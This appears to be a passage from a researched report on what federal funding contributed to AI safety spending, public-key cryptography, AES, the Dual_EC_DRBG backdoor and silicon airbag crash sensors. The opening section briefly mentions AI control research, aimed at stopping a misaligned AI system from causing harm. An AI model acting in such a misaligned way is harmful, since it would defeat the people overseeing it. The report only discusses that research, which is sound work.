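None of this shows that the right share is a third rather than a tenth or a half, and the paper doesn't explain the choice. The economics paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the size of the danger instead. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. The paper suggests that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In the US that would be about $1.5 trillion, or 14 times the middle estimate for all AI research, although the money could go to any kind of protection. People who disagree widely about the risk are unlikely to agree on a percentage. Someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would get $1.5 billion, which is less than the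 field already spends.

A fixed share can also be misleading. Suppose a company spends $100 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety, and three years later spends $300 million of $6 billion. Its safety spending has tripled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%. The company could raise the share by moving some ordinary product testing into the safety budget, without making anyone safer. Even an honest attempt to reach a third quickly would run short of researchers, since $35 billion is about $57 million for each of the 620 in the 2025 count.

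The biggest problem with a ratio is that it doesn't measure whether the research is useful. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate AI papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes subjects such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, and companies' legal liabilities. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 657 were on interpretability and only nine on AI control, which tries to stop a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Many control researchers publish outside these conferences, so this count understates their work. But a company could still meet the one-third target by paying for more research on the most popular subjects without spending more on the neglected ones.

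## How did federal money contribute to modern encryption?

Federal grants paid for part of the research behind public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet. The government also set the main encryption standards, although IBM designed one of the two best-known ciphers and a pair of Belgian researchers designed the other. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried to restrict academic research on encryption and almost certainly planted a weakness in a later federal standard.

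### How public-key cryptography works

Encryption uses a key, usually a long number, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient normally needed the same secret key, so they had to share it in advance, for example by courier. Every pair of people in a network needed a different key, so a network of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys.

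*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed giving each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. The system is secure as long as nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Diffie and Hellman, who were at Stanford, also suggested a way for two people to agree on a shared key while an eavesdropper listens. They did not yet have a practical public-key cipher.

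Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found one in April 1977. Rivest and Shamir proposed many methods and Adleman broke most of them, according to Rivest (2026), in *On the growth of cryptography*. The one that survived, RSA, relies on the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to recover them from the product. With small numbers, it works like this:

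1. Choose two primes, p = 61 and q = 53, and multiply them to get n = 3,233.
2. Calculate (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3,120.
3. Choose a number that has no factor in common with 3,120, such as e = 17. The public key is n and e.
4. Find a number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3,120. Here d = 2,753 works, because 17 × 2,753 = 46,801 = (15 × 3,120) + 1. This is the private key.

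Suppose the message is the number 65. The sender raises it to the power 17, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder. The sender can avoid writing out 65¹⁷, which has 31 digits, by taking remainders along the way. Squaring 65 leaves a remainder of 992. Squaring each remainder in turn gives 1,232 for 65⁴, 1,547 for 65⁸ and 789 for 65¹⁶. Multiplying 789 by 65 leaves 2,790, which is the encrypted message. The recipient raises 2,790 to the power 2,753, takes the remainder in the same way, and gets 65 back.

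This works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the 18th century. It implies that 65 to the power 3,120 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3,233. Encrypting and then decrypting raises 65 to the power 46,801, which is 15 times 3,120, plus 1. Each 3,120 in the exponent contributes a factor of 1, so the final remainder is 65.

An eavesdropper knows 3,233, 17 and 2,790, but the easiest known way to find d is to factor 3,233 into 61 and 53. This is easy with a number this small, but the product in a typical modern RSA key has more than 600 digits.

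### Which grants paid for it?

The original papers on modern encryption acknowledge federal funding. Diffie and Hellman's article acknowledges partial support from NSF grant ENG 10173, and a later paper they submitted in 1978 acknowledges the same grant. The RSA paper acknowledges NSF grant MCS76-14294 and Office of Naval Research grant N00014-67-A-0204-0063. The acknowledgments don't give amounts, so they don't show how much of the work the government paid for.

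They also don't show that the government set out to improve encryption. The "76" in the MIT grant's number suggests that NSF awarded it in 1976, before RSA existed. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman wrote that Diffie and Hellman's article, published that November, had motivated their research. NSF was therefore probably supporting computer science in general, and the researchers used some of that support to follow up Diffie and Hellman's idea. The "67" in the Navy's number probably refers to an even older agreement with MIT.

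Private money turned the idea into products. MIT applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977 and received it in 1983, the year the inventors started their company. The company's early customers included Lotus, Motorola, Apple and Microsoft. Demand grew much faster once the World Wide Web arrived in the 1990s, long after the grants that supported the original research.

### The fight over who could fund cryptography

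In 1975 an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA was the only agency with legal authority to fund cryptography research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that NSF's lawyers found no basis for such exclusive authority. In May 1977, about a month after the invention of RSA, two NSA representatives visited NSF to discuss coordinating their policies. An NSF programme officer agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for review, but said NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons. NSF kept the right to make its own decisions.

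The NSA and the researchers had opposing worries, and both turned out to be right. The NSA worried that published research could help foreign governments build codes it couldn't break, or show them that their existing codes were weak. Research could also endanger American codes, since the government kept encryption machines in use for decades. *Keeping Secrets* (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014) describes the researchers' worry that businesses would need protection as society came to depend on computers.

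The dispute became more serious in the summer of 1980, when the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wrote to NSF about research proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that both men contact the NSA about funding instead.

NSF approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980 on the condition that he report any results that might need to be classified and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography research to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. After MIT and NSF agreed on different terms, Rivest received a grant in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA's letter.

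The NSA then started its own programme of unclassified research grants, and researchers began sending it papers for voluntary review before publication. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and it resolved both cases with the researchers. George Davida, a computer scientist who had briefly been under a government secrecy order for an encryption device, opposed even voluntary review because it could lead to a compulsory system.

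The NSA's objections delayed at least one grant and led to conditions on another, but the research continued because NSF didn't need the NSA's approval to fund cryptography.

### Britain's secret discovery

Researchers at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans did. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out the basic idea, along with versions of both RSA and the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, according to *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013). Inman claimed that the NSA had made the discovery even earlier, but never provided evidence.

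Even if NSF hadn't funded Diffie and Hellman, someone else would probably have discovered public-key cryptography fairly soon. British researchers and Ralph Merkle, then a student, also came up with the idea independently, and all of these discoveries happened within about ten years of each other.

However, the public did not benefit from the British discovery for more than 20 years. Banks and software companies could use the American version because its inventors published it. The American grants probably made public-key cryptography available sooner, perhaps by several years, but the public would probably have gotten it eventually without them. No one can say exactly how much sooner, because the work also had other support.

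### DES and AES

Public-key methods are slow, so most systems use them only to agree on a temporary secret key. They then encrypt the data with a faster cipher that uses the same key at both ends. The government contributed to these faster ciphers mainly by choosing and testing standards, so that different companies' products would work together and buyers would know which ciphers to trust.

IBM developed the first federal encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, published it in 1977. The NSA worked closely with IBM on the design and reportedly changed part of it without explaining why, which led many people to suspect a back door, or hidden way in. IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed in the 1990s that this part protected DES against a powerful attack that academic researchers hadn't discovered when DES was designed.

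DES's short key was a more serious weakness. It had 56 bits (ones and zeros), which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. That was a lot in 1977, but by 1999 a network of nearly 100,000 computers could find a key in less than a day by trying one after another. As a stopgap, NIST told agencies to use Triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three keys and is much slower.

NIST held an open competition for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 it asked for ciphers that used keys of at least 128 bits and were royalty-free worldwide. It received 21 entries, accepted 15 from a dozen or so countries and published them so that cryptographers could try to break them. In 2000, after two rounds of public scrutiny, it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST's evaluators rated three of the other four finalists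 higher for security margin, but Rijndael was fast, simple and secure enough.

American taxpayers paid NIST's staff to run the competition, write the standard and oversee the testing of products that used it, but they mostly didn't pay for the cipher's design. NIST's work cost about $58 million between 1996 and 2017, in 2017 dollars. Cryptographers elsewhere did a great deal of unpaid work trying to break the entries, and the NSA contributed an estimated 13 person-years of analysis.

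### Did AES really return $1,976 for every dollar?

In 2018 NIST published a study it had commissioned, which estimated the benefits of its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) programme at 29, 70 or 1,976 times the cost. NIST publicised the largest estimate, about $250 billion, as a minimum. The study's survey is good evidence that AES was worth its cost, but the ratio of 1,976 isn't believable.

Leech and colleagues surveyed companies and government agencies that used encryption, and companies that built it into products. They asked them what they would have spent if AES hadn't existed. For example, AES was about six times as fast as Triple DES in one test, so users estimated how much more they would have had to spend on encryption with slower processing. They also asked about the cost of making incompatible products work together, delays to industry standards and lost sales.

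The survey received 169 responses, but only 74 contained enough figures to estimate any benefits directly. The three ratios come from extending those 74 answers to larger and larger groups. Benefits and costs in the table are 2017 values, with 7% a year added to earlier amounts, so costs of $58 million become $127 million.

| Whose benefits count | Benefits | NIST's costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
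| 74 respondents with usable figures | $3.6 billion | $127 million | 29 to 1 |
| All 169 respondents | $8.9 billion | $127 million | 70 to 1 |
| Seven sectors of the US economy | $250.6 billion | $127 million | 1,976 to 1 |

Leech and colleagues got from 29 to 70 by using a statistical model to predict the benefits for the other 95 respondents, who gave no usable figures, based on their industry and type of organisation. These predictions make up nearly 60% of the $8.9 billion. On average, they are slightly larger than the benefits for respondents who gave usable figures. This could be right if the 95 came from industries that use more encryption, but they may also have left the questions blank because they had little to report.

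The jump from 70 to 1,976 is much less reliable. The study scaled up each sector's benefits according to the share of its workers that respondents employed. The 13 respondents in health care and social assistance employed about 0.45% of that sector's workers, so the study multiplied their $555 million in benefits by 224. The result, $124.4 billion, is half of the total for the whole economy. Without this sector, the ratio would be about 1,000.

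There is little reason to think those 13 organisations were typical. The survey went out partly through associations for information-security managers, whose employers probably rely on encryption more than most. The benefit of AES per employee also differs between a small nursing home and a large hospital network. With only 13 respondents, one organisation with unusually large benefits could change the national estimate by tens of billions of dollars.

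Leech and colleagues argue that even their largest estimate is too low. They left out sectors with fewer than ten respondents, and many respondents mentioned benefits they couldn't quantify. They also assumed that without AES each organisation would have had to deal with only one extra cipher, though many expected more. These are fair points, but they can't make up for scaling a few answers to an entire economy.

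### What would have happened without NIST?

All three ratios assume that without AES, the market would have split between competing ciphers. About 71% of the answers to a survey question on this predicted some kind of split, while 19% predicted that industry would settle on one strong alternative. The alternative respondents suggested most often was Twofish, which was an entry in NIST's competition and might not have existed without AES.

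But other good ciphers were available before the competition, including Blowfish, IDEA and RC5, and two Japanese companies published Camellia, which is similar to AES, in 2000. In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Bruce Schneier, who designed Blowfish and led the team behind Twofish, doubts that AES was worth billions to the economy, because cryptographers would have produced alternatives to Triple DES that people accepted and used. He agrees that a trusted standard is worth far more than it costs, so the disagreement is over how much of that value would have been lost without NIST.

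The study's scenario supports Schneier's objection. In it, the market is split from 1997 until about 2005, and then Camellia or a similar cipher comes into widespread use. The study still counts benefits through 2017, on the grounds that some of the problems of having several ciphers would have remained. About 88% of the 74 respondents' discounted benefits come after 2005.

A simple test is to assume that an equally good alternative would have taken over completely by a certain date, and to count no benefits after it. The ratio for the 74 respondents would fall from 29 to about 3.5 if that date were the end of 2005, or to about 8 if it were the end of 2009. The 2005 date is probably too early, because organisations change ciphers slowly. Private companies in the survey first adopted AES in 2010 on average, nine years after it became a standard.

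Even a ratio of 3.5 is a good return, and it sets the whole cost of NIST's programme against the benefits to just 74 organisations. If their answers were three times too high, the programme would still have paid for itself, without counting any other users of AES. Including the costs of the NSA and of other cryptographers would lower the ratio, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. AES almost certainly repaid its public funding many times over, although nobody knows whether the multiple is closer to ten or to several hundred.

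### The weakened standard

In 2006, NIST also approved a standard that made encryption less safe. The standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, was one of four methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. Attackers who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out that number from the result is extremely hard. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It uses the point sQ to produce its output and the point sP to produce its next secret number.

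Whoever chose P and Q could know a number d for which P = dQ. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but a computer can easily try the 65,000 or so possibilities to reconstruct sQ. An attacker who knows d can then multiply sQ by it to get sP, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP. This reveals the generator's next secret number, and from then on the attacker can predict everything it produces.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that such a number could exist, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had it. The NSA had supplied the standard's values for P and Q without publicly explaining how it chose them. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the method and later removed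 it from the standard.

The damage also reached technology companies. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA, the company that grew out of the MIT invention, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly using a flawed generator. Two years later, Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used a version of the same method. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q with another value, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

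NIST lost a lot of trust among cryptographers, and some developers turned to elliptic curves that it had played no part in choosing. US law had required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST hadn't always had enough expertise to challenge the NSA's advice. In 2014 outside experts reviewing NIST's work told it to hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge that advice and reject it when necessary.

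The scandal did much less harm to AES's reputation. In the 2018 survey, half of the private companies that gave a date finished moving their data centres to AES in 2016 or later, well after the Snowden leaks. AES was easier to trust because two Belgians had designed it and cryptographers around the world had spent years publicly trying to break it.

The AES study didn't include losses from Dual_EC_DRBG, the weakened standard. This is reasonable for a study of one programme, but the ratios can't be used to judge all of NIST's work on encryption. Those losses are unknown, partly because people who exploit a back door rarely disclose it.

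### Replacing RSA

NIST is now using open competition to replace the public-key methods that federal grants helped create. A powerful enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, could break RSA and the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Ciphers like AES are at much less risk, according to a NIST presentation (Regenscheid, 2026).

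The new methods depend on different mathematical problems. NIST's web page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, last updated June 2026) lists three finished standards, all published in August 2024. One is for agreeing on keys, and the other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A fourth standard is in development, and in March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a backup method for agreeing on keys. SecurityWeek reported that NIST expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027.

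The government is in a hurry because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a good enough quantum computer exists. *NIST PQC Standardization Project* (Moody, 2025) gave 2035 as the deadline for moving federal systems to quantum-proof encryption. In June 2026, a presidential order set earlier deadlines for the most important systems, the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that agencies must also send their migration plans to the White House budget office.

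In October 2026 NIST published its final guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will disallow public-key methods vulnerable to quantum computers under its standards after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

Adoption has spread beyond the government. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun putting the new methods into their products. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish switching by 2029. This looks much faster than the spread of AES, but large technology companies usually move before ordinary businesses, many of which may still be using RSA well into the 2030s.

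## How did federal money contribute to airbag crash sensors?

Federal money supported university research on the manufacturing technique behind the silicon crash sensor, and a missile-defence programme paid for another design that car makers adopted. But Analog Devices, the Massachusetts company that made the best-known sensor, spent far more on that sensor than NSF spent on the whole field in the early years, and an airbag mandate gave the company a market. DARPA, which often gets the credit, started its large programme only after the chip was on sale. The chip made airbags cheaper, but it probably accounts for few of the lives airbags have saved, because mechanical sensors already worked.

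### How a car decides to fire an airbag

An airbag has to inflate before the driver hits the steering wheel, so the car has only about 15 to 30 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to detect a crash. It also has to ignore potholes and minor bumps, and the strength of the jolt isn't enough to distinguish these from a crash. A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops in a tenth of a second decelerates at an average of about 14 g, or 14 times the acceleration due to gravity. A pothole might shake the sensor at 20 g, but for only two milliseconds.

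The crash differs from the pothole in how much speed the car loses. The pothole changes the sensor's speed by about 1.4 km/h, while the crash slows the car by 10 km/h in the first 20 milliseconds and by another 40 km/h soon afterwards.

The ball-in-tube sensor, usually dated to 1967, mechanically distinguishes a serious crash from a brief jolt. A magnet holds a steel ball at one end of a tube. When the car slows sharply, the ball keeps moving and breaks away from the magnet. The ball fits the tube so closely that the air squeezing past slows it down. After a brief jolt, the magnet pulls the ball back before it reaches the other end. In a serious crash, the deceleration lasts long enough for the ball to get there, where it touches two electrical contacts and completes the circuit that fires the airbag.

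David Breed's mechanical crash sensor used the same principle as a mortar fuse he had redesigned for his thesis at MIT, according to *Meet the MIT Alumnus Who Helped Make Airbags a Reality* (Fox, 2015). His older brother had been working on the fuse. The brothers' company made fuses for rockets and bombs, then spent a decade developing and marketing the sensor before winning a contract with Ford in the early 1980s. Its technology was soon in 90% of airbags. Military spending may therefore have contributed to the mechanical sensor too, although Fox doesn't say who paid for the work on the fuse.

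The main drawback of mechanical crash sensors was cost. Each car needed several of them, connected by long cables, and the whole system cost more than $100, according to the business-school case study *Analog Devices, Incorporated* (Trimble, 2002).

### A moving part inside a chip

The silicon sensor does the same job with a weight too small to see. It is a microelectromechanical system (MEMS), a device that combines microscopic moving parts with electronics. Acoustics Today (2009) describes the usual design, in which tiny springs hold the weight above the surface of the chip. Rows of fingers stick out from the weight between fixed fingers. When the car slows, the weight shifts slightly and the gaps between the fingers change.

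Two conductors separated by a gap can store electric charge, and their capacitance is how much they store at a given voltage. A narrower gap means a higher capacitance. As the weight moves, the capacitance rises on one side of each moving finger and falls on the other. The circuit uses the difference to measure how hard the car is slowing.

The movement is extremely small. A spring pulls back with a force of kx, where k is its stiffness and x is how far it has stretched. To slow the weight along with the car, this force has to equal the weight's mass, m, times the acceleration, a. So x = ma/k. Engineers usually know how fast the weight would vibrate if left alone, rather than k and m separately. That frequency, multiplied by 2π, is the angular frequency, ω, and ω² = k/m. The distance is therefore

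x = a/ω²

Judy, in *Evolution of Integrated Inertial MEMS Technology*, gives a frequency of 24.5 kHz, or 24,500 vibrations a second, for the ADXL76, an airbag sensor that Analog Devices introduced in 1996. At 50 g:

- a = 50 × 9.81 = 490 metres per second squared
- ω = 2π × 24,500 = about 154,000 radians per second
- x = 490 ÷ 154,000² = about 0.000000021 metres, or 21 nanometres

A 21-nanometre shift is roughly a four-thousandth of the width of a human hair. If the gap between the fingers were 1.3 micrometres, it would change the capacitance by about 1.6%. Judy puts the ADXL76's sensing capacitance at 100 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), so the circuit would have to detect a change of about 1.6 femtofarads. Putting the circuit on the same chip as the weight helps, because wires between separate chips add unwanted capacitance that can swamp such a small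 signal.

The company's first airbag sensor, the ADXL50, instead used electrical force to hold the weight almost still and measured how much force that took. Judy explains that engineers weren't yet sure the silicon springs would keep their properties over time. Once they had evidence that the material was stable, they let the weight move freely, which helped halve the size of the chip.

The chip only measures deceleration. A separate processor adds up the readings over time, much as the ball does by travelling along its tube, and determines whether to fire the airbag.

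### What Berkeley contributed

The easiest way to make a microscopic weight was to carve it out of a solid piece of silicon, which is called bulk micromachining. Surface micromachining builds the weight on top of the silicon instead. The manufacturer lays down a thin film of silicon dioxide, covers it with a film of polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals) and cuts the polysilicon into the shape of the weight, springs and fingers. Acid then dissolves the silicon dioxide but not the polysilicon, so the weight hangs free. In Analog Devices' earliest version of the process, the polysilicon was two micrometres thick and the gap beneath it was 1.6 micrometres.

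Roger Howe and Richard Muller perfected this technique with polysilicon at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1980s. Huggins (2013), in *Anatomy of the Berkeley Sensor & Actuator Center (BSAC)*, lists it as a first for the centre, which he directed. The claim is reasonable for polysilicon but not for surface micromachining in general, because Howe and Muller themselves date the basic process to the 1960s in a review with Bustillo, *Surface Micromachining for Microelectromechanical Systems*.

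Surface micromachining suited airbags because it was cheap. Judy writes that carved sensors were already accurate enough, but there was no obvious way to make them cheaply. With surface micromachining, manufacturers could make smaller chips using much of the equipment they already had for ordinary electronics. The weight inside the sensor is around a microgram, about a thousand times lighter than a carved one, so random vibration disturbs it more. This matters less in an airbag sensor, which has to detect very large decelerations.

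Howe's dissertation, finished in May 1984, was about a vapour sensor. The research doesn't seem to have been aimed at crash safety, just as the NSF grant that supported RSA probably wasn't aimed at better encryption.

### How much did NSF pay?

NSF was the main early federal funder of MEMS research. The National Research Council's *Microelectromechanical Systems* (1997) puts NSF's early support for the field at less than $1 million a year, all of it for demonstrating prototypes. Muller chaired the expert committee that wrote the report, and Richard Payne, who had led the sensor project at Analog Devices, was a member. Both were well placed to know, and Muller had little reason to play down the public contribution to his own field.

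In 1986 NSF began supporting Berkeley's sensor centre through a programme that helps universities work with companies. Howe had finished his dissertation by then, so that award can't have paid for it. Huggins doesn't name the earlier grants. NSF probably funded at least part of the work, but the evidence is weaker than for public-key cryptography, where the original papers list the grant numbers.

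The NSF award could still have helped the technique reach industry. Companies that join the centre pay a fee and see results before publication. Analog Devices had been a member for more than 20 years by autumn 2011, so it had joined by 1991, around the time it was finishing its first airbag sensor.

Analog Devices had started on the idea before that. Trimble writes that in the mid-1980s a visiting professor told Steve Sherman, one of its chip designers, that a chip could have moving parts. The company also had a summer intern whose father had designed acceleration sensors for missile guidance. Both stories suggest that publicly funded knowledge reached the company through personal contacts, but Trimble names neither the professor nor the father, so it is impossible to trace the money.

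### The missile-defence sensor

Another airbag sensor began as a part for missile interceptors. Around 1989, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the US missile-defence programme, paid Silicon Designs to develop a small accelerometer that could survive radiation in space. An interceptor steers by firing small rockets, and the accelerometer measured how much each firing changed the interceptor's speed.

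Silicon Designs later licensed the design, and the licensees modified it for airbags. Space Foundation's *Miniature Accelerometer*, written for the device's 1999 induction into the foundation's hall of fame, says the device was in about half the cars then sold in the US. It gives no source, and an award citation is likely to be generous. Trimble names Motorola as Analog Devices' main competitor in 2002 and doesn't mention Silicon Designs, although a licensee could have been selling sensors under its own name.

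Even if the true share was much lower than half, the missile programme is the more direct link between federal money and airbags. The government paid a company to build a particular device, and a modified version of it went into cars, whereas at Berkeley it funded research on a general technique that private companies had to turn into a product. Like the Berkeley research, the missile programme wasn't meant to make cars safer, and the citation doesn't include its spending.

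### DARPA came later

DARPA gets credit for the airbag chip because it later became a major funder of MEMS research. *Microelectromechanical Systems*, a page on DARPA's website, dates the start of the agency's substantial funding to 1994. By then Analog Devices had introduced its first airbag sensor.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Howe finishes his dissertation at Berkeley |
| 1986 | NSF begins supporting the Berkeley centre |
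| 1989 | Analog Devices gives its sensor project a formal budget |
| 1991 | Analog Devices signs its first contract, with Siemens, for a Saab airbag |
| 1992 | Analog Devices introduces the ADXL50 |
| 1993 | It ships its first airbag sensors |
| 1994 | DARPA begins its large MEMS programme |

Analog Devices' official history, *The Innovation Engine* (2018), gives the 1992 date, and the head of its MEMS division gives the 1993 date in Semiconductor Digest's *Analog* (2002). Judy dates the ADXL50 to 1991 in one place and 1994 in another, perhaps because he meant different stages of its development. But Analog Devices signed a contract in 1991 and shipped sensors in 1993, so it can't have depended on a programme that started in 1994.

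DARPA's goals included guiding weapons, tracking soldiers and detecting biological weapons, but not developing airbags. It may have made smaller grants before 1994, and it helped the field afterwards. By 1997 the Defense Department was spending more than $50 million a year on MEMS, at least 50 times NSF's early support, and DARPA was sponsoring production runs at Analog Devices. Later generations of airbag sensors may well have benefited from this support.

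### What Analog Devices paid

Sherman and Payne had no official budget until 1989, so they worked on the sensor in their spare time and borrowed colleagues and equipment. Payne then attracted car makers by predicting that Analog Devices could sell the sensor for $5. In its contract with Siemens, the company agreed to cut the price from $11 to $5 over six years.

This was a risky promise, because at first only about 10% of the chips worked. The company had to make about ten chips for each one that worked, so at a price of $5 it could spend at most about 50 cents on each chip before it lost money. If half the chips worked, it could spend $2.50, but the share that worked didn't pass 50% until around 2000.

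By 1996 the business was losing tens of millions of dollars a year, and its losses reached a record in 1997. The chief executive, Jerry Fishman, was willing to sell it or shut it down, but Ray Stata, the company's co-founder and chairman, took over managing it and spent nearly $100 million on a dedicated factory. "Nobody ever imagined that we would invest as much as we had," Stata said later. Trimble thinks the company would have closed the business if Stata hadn't stepped in.

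The business first made an annual profit in 2001. In 2002 it had almost $100 million in revenue and an operating margin of about 12%, so it earned up to $12 million. Trimble estimates that at this rate the business would need another decade to recover the company's investment, which implies that about $120 million was still outstanding. NSF's early support for the entire field would have come to less than $10 million over a decade.

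Trimble's history, which draws on internal documents and interviews with the people in charge, doesn't mention any federal funding. Analog Devices seems to have had some outside help, since the company's own history says that Delphi, a parts maker owned by General Motors, contributed to the engineering costs. But Analog Devices provided most of the money and took nearly all of the risk.

NSF's contribution may still have been important. Early research usually costs much less than building a factory, but without the Berkeley technique Analog Devices might have had nothing worth investing in. Other people could have developed the technique, though, since surface micromachining was already about 20 years old and chip makers had used polysilicon for years. As with public-key cryptography, the grants probably brought the technology forward by some years rather than making it possible.

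### What the airbag mandate did

The government's biggest contribution to the sensor was probably the law that required airbags. Judy says the mandate created a market for more than ten million cheap, reliable and accurate sensors a year, and that no existing product met all of those requirements.

The mandate came in two stages, which company histories tend to treat as one. On 11 July 1984 the Transportation Department issued a rule requiring cars to protect people in the front seats without their having to do anything. An earlier version was due to take effect in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration cancelled it, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the department hadn't properly justified the cancellation. The new rule applied to 10% of cars built from September 1986 and to all cars built from September 1989.

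But the 1984 rule let car makers install seat belts that fastened themselves instead of airbags, and many did because the belts were cheaper. The rule would also have lapsed if states with two thirds of the population had passed strict enough seat-belt laws. Congress then passed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, which the president signed on 18 December 1991. It required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all cars built from 1 September 1997, and in light trucks a year later.

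When Analog Devices gave the sensor project a budget in 1989, it was betting that car makers would choose airbags, and Trimble notes that airbags were only one possible use for the sensor. The company's history is therefore not quite right in saying that airbags became mandatory in the 1980s and that the company then spotted an opportunity. The first contract was for a Swedish car, so the American mandate wasn't the only source of demand. After the 1991 law, though, every car maker selling in the US knew it would need crash sensors for its whole range within six years.

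The law let car makers choose the sensor, so Analog Devices still had to compete on price, which was its biggest advantage. Delphi was making its own carved silicon sensors, a type that sold for about $25, according to Analog Devices' history. Delphi still agreed to be the first American customer if Analog Devices could deliver its sensor for $5.

Airbags were also the only large market. The company's original business plan expected 70% of revenue to come from products other than cars, such as games and appliances, but in 2002 airbag makers still provided 85%. Without the mandate, the business would probably have lost even more money in the 1990s and been much harder for Stata to defend.

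### Did the sensor save 7,000 lives a year?

Huggins writes that accelerometers in airbag systems "have been estimated to save more than 7,000 lives per year" in the US, but doesn't say who made the estimate. The figure is far too high. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, estimates that frontal airbags saved about 2,200 lives in 2012, close to when Huggins was writing, and 2,790 in 2017.

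NHTSA estimates how many lives airbags save by counting the people who died in seats with airbags and calculating how many more would have died without them. It estimates that a frontal airbag reduces the risk of death by about 14% for someone without a seat belt and 11% for someone wearing one. If 86 unbelted people died despite their airbags, about 100 would have died without them, so the airbags saved 14.

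By the same method, airbags could not have saved 7,000 people in a year. Even at 14% effectiveness, that would require another 43,000 people to have died despite having an airbag, but only about 32,000 people died on American roads in 2011, including pedestrians and motorcyclists. NHTSA's figures leave out side airbags, but these would have to save far more lives than frontal airbags to make up the difference.

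Huggins may have confused a running total with an annual figure. By NHTSA's count, the total number of people saved by frontal airbags passed 7,000 in about 2001 and had reached 50,457 by the end of 2017.

Most of those lives shouldn't count as benefits of the silicon sensor. Cars had airbags with mechanical sensors before Analog Devices sold its first chip, and the law would have required airbags whether or not the chip existed. Carmakers were also slow to adopt the chip. The National Research Council reports that American sales of MEMS accelerometers for airbags were only $15 million in 1994. If each sensor cost $10, that would be 1.5 million sensors, in a year when Americans bought about 15 million new cars and light trucks. So most of the people whom airbags saved in the mid-1990s were probably in cars that used a ball in a tube or some other kind of sensor.

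The silicon sensor could have saved additional lives in two ways. Cheaper sensors may have persuaded some car makers to install airbags before they had to, or in countries that didn't require them. Acoustics Today says the low cost helped make airbags standard in all cars, although US law would have required them anyway. Small, cheap sensors also made it easier to put several in each car, and Trimble credits newer versions with making side airbags and rollover protection possible. No one seems to have estimated how many additional lives the sensor saved. If it accounted for 5% of the lives that frontal airbags saved in 2017, for example, that would be about 140 people.

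The cost savings are easier to estimate. Replacing a $100 mechanical system with a $5 chip in 15 million vehicles a year would save about $1.4 billion annually. This is an upper limit, because the chip also needs a processor and other electronics, and mechanical sensors would probably have become cheaper too. Compared with the $25 carved silicon sensor, the chip would save $300 million a year. Even that would have covered Analog Devices' outstanding investment in about five months, but most of the benefit went to car makers and their customers as a spillover.

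### The people airbags killed

Early airbags also killed people who would otherwise have survived. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Nearly 90% of these deaths were in vehicles made before the 1998 model year. About two thirds of the victims were passengers, and almost all of those passengers were children. Many of the children were not wearing seat belts or were in rear-facing child seats close to the airbag.

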